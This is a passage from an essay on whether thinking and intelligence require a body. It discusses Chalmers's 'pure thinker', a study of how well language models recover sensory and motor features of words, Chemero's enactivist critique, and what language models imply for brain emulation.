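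Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has no mental images and has never had any senses, including a sense of its own body. He compares it to the "floating man" imagined by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. This man comes into existence suspended in air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and knows that he exists although he perceives nothing. Chalmers's own example is an AI system with no inputs that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

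We can apparently imagine a system that thinks without sensing, and do so without contradiction. Chalmers takes this as a reason to believe such a system is possible, unless thinking has a hidden nature that ties it to sensing. He considers several theories of how it might, and finds that the evidence supports only their weaker versions. Some concepts, such as red, plausibly depend on the senses, but it is much less plausible that the concept of two does. Similarly, some thinking may involve the body, but there is little reason to believe that all of it must. He makes the same point about the extended mind thesis, which he and Clark never meant to apply to all thinking.

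A pure thinker would have a limited mental life. It could think about itself, logic, causes and whatever might be causing its thoughts, but it could not fully understand redness, pain or how to ride a bicycle. Language would greatly expand what it could think about. If it received sentences about Barack Obama, it could think about him, because the word "Obama" would connect it to him through the people who had used the word. Most of us think about Obama this way, since we have never met him.

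Chalmers argues only that a lack of senses wouldn't prevent language models from thinking, not that they do think. An enactivist will say that his arithmetical system isn't thinking, because nothing matters to it. Chalmers answers critics who claim that thinking has a hidden nature by calling what the system does "schminking" and saying that a machine that schminked would be on a par with people who think. This reply is persuasive if we care about what thinking achieves, but it won't persuade someone who believes that a thinker must have something at stake, and whose main objection was never the lack of senses.

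His argument also leaves open how a pure thinker would come to exist. Chalmers says that a person born with no working senses would very probably never learn to think. Thought without senses could therefore be possible even if a mind can't develop without them, and the question of development matters more to anyone trying to build a mind.

Chalmers also considers whether senses make a model better at tasks that involve only text. OpenAI's GPT-4 came in one version trained only on text and another that also used images, and the two did about equally well on law school exams and similar tests. Other researchers found that models trained on text about colours arrange the colours in nearly the same pattern as models trained on images. A little extra training can adapt a text model's representations to controlling a body. Chalmers suggests that text may supply much of the background that Dreyfus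 thought only a body could provide.

### How much of a flower text can convey

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured what a model can learn about human concepts without human senses. They compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 English words with people's ratings from two existing surveys. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

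The surveys covered 18 features of each concept. Seven were not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is and how easy it is to imagine. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five were about movement, such as how much people experience a flower through actions of the hands or torso. Each model rated the words four times. At first, the models' answers to the questions about senses and movement kept mentioning that the models had no bodies, so Xu and colleagues asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

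People also disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than the people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Kind of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
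| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The models did worst on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may rarely write about how they move when dealing with a thing, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The first explanation can account for much of the result, since few sentences mention what your torso does when you pick a flower.

GPT-4 did much better than the other models. Xu and colleagues compared its ranking of the words with people's, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. GPT-4 scored 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for movements of the hand and arm. It had learned from images as well as text, and its advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest for features closely related to vision. How closely a feature was related to vision explained 70 percent of the variation in that advantage. In the same comparison between Gemini,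 which had also learned from images, and PaLM, which had not, it explained 26 percent.

This suggests that pictures help, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and its developers have not published the details. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. Better training may therefore provide some of the same benefit as pictures. The four main models date from 2023, so we can't tell from these results how well current ones would do.

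The study supports Chalmers's prediction that a system without senses would have only a partial grasp of sensory concepts. It is evidence about human-like mental states more than about intelligent performance, since a machine can prove theorems without knowing which parts of the body people use to experience a flower. Even as evidence about mental states it is indirect, because a model could score perfectly by predicting what people say about smelling flowers without ever having smelled one.

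### Whether the models borrow our bodies

Embodied theorists can reply that language models depend on human bodies. A blog post from the Donders Institute points out that people act on a chatbot's answers and then like, dislike or ignore them. These responses can guide further training. The post concludes that a chatbot has no body but "moves through ours", with a delay. The text that models learn from also records what people have seen, touched and done.

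This is true, but because the models all learn from human writing, their success can't show that intelligence could arise in a world where nothing had ever had a body. The models also learn inefficiently. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, an earlier model, learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. A child needs far less language, perhaps because a child can also see and touch the things people are talking about.

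But if text can pass on what people have learned through their bodies, as the reply assumes, then an intelligent machine does not need a body of its own, because engineers can use the text instead. People also rely on the experience of others. A historian who has never been in a battle can write well about one by reading soldiers' letters.

Some skills may be impossible to pass on in this way. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a book, and the models' poor results on movement suggest that text leaves out a lot of what we learn through our bodies. A robot could learn some of it through practice, as the virtual rats did. This is a reason to expect artificial bodies to be useful for physical skills, but not to think that proving theorems requires a body.

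### Performing without caring

In *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*, the philosopher and psychologist Chemero (2023) regards language models as impressive technology but denies that they can replace theories of how people think. He argues that such theories must treat people as embodied, social animals who live among material things, other people and a culture.

In the University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023), Chemero accepts that AI is intelligent in the everyday sense. But he says that language models don't know what their sentences mean and "don't give a damn". People care about their survival and the world they live in because they are living bodies. A model only adds one likely word after another, and Chemero thinks this is why models make things up.

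Chemero's claim about caring applies the enactive argument to chatbots. The models' achievements don't refute it, because a proof is just as valid if whatever found it didn't care whether the theorem was true. For the same reason, his argument can't be used to set a limit on what models will be able to do.

The claim about making things up is different, because it concerns performance. Caring about the truth helps people avoid mistakes, but a machine can avoid them in other ways. The proof checker Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a model that invents one has to try again. Outside mathematics there is often no such check, and invented answers remain a problem. But better fact-checking would reduce the problem whether or not the model had anything at stake.

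Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* accepts that language models have passed Turing's original test by many measures, but says that "something profound is still missing". The title suggests one way to defend this view. Elephants are intelligent although they can't write poetry, so intelligence must involve more than writing poetry. If "general intelligence" includes finding water in a drought and raising a calf, a machine without a body doesn't have it. But this is a choice about how to define "intelligence", and it doesn't identify any intellectual task that requires a body.

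### Depending on tools and people

A language model rarely works alone. Lean checked AlphaProof's steps, people translated the problems for it, and its proofs relied on centuries of earlier mathematics. An agent doing freelance work uses software that other people wrote and follows a client's instructions. A defender of the extended mind thesis might therefore credit the whole system of model, tools and people, not the model alone.

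The same is true of human achievements. A mathematician works with paper, colleagues and a library, and hardly anyone could prove much without them. Depending on tools and people makes a model more like a human thinker, and it doesn't mean that the model needs a body. The human share of the work could also shrink, as it did when the next year's models read the Olympiad problems without a translator. If models chose their own problems and solved them without guidance, this reply would apply only to the knowledge they had inherited.

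Tools give a model something like the closed loop of action and feedback that embodied theorists consider important. An agent writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Its surroundings are software, but embodied theorists could count this arrangement as a minimal kind of body. Their claim that intelligence needs a body might then survive, but it would no longer be an objection to building intelligent machines, because any computer can provide such a body.

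### Neither emulations nor copies of brains

Language models are only loosely brain-inspired. They are artificial neural networks, but their designers did not copy the circuits of a particular brain, and the models have no equivalent of a brainstem or hormones. They are therefore evidence about whether intelligent performance needs a body, but not about whether an emulated brain would have a mind.

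Even if language models don't care about anything, an emulation might, because a good emulation would include whatever a human brain contributes to caring, which a language model may lack. The models' trouble with pictures is also no reason to expect the same of an emulation, which would include the visual system of someone who had spent years looking at things. The models' success doesn't show that an emulation could do without a body, either. A human brain developed to control a body and respond to it, so removing the body might badly disrupt the brain, whereas a language model has no such connections to lose.

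The models do weaken one argument for emulation as a route to AGI. Part of emulation's appeal was that engineers could reproduce intelligence without understanding it, by copying a brain that already had it. Training a neural network offers the same advantage. AlphaProof learned to solve Olympiad problems without anyone having a complete theory of how to solve them or scanning a mathematician's brain, while no brain larger than a fruit fly's has been completely mapped.

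Ideas from neuroscience may still help with the tasks that models do badly, and the remaining human abilities may prove impossible to reproduce without them. But anyone who claims that AGI can come only from copying the brain now has to explain why a method that has already reproduced many human abilities without copying the brain would fail to reproduce the rest.
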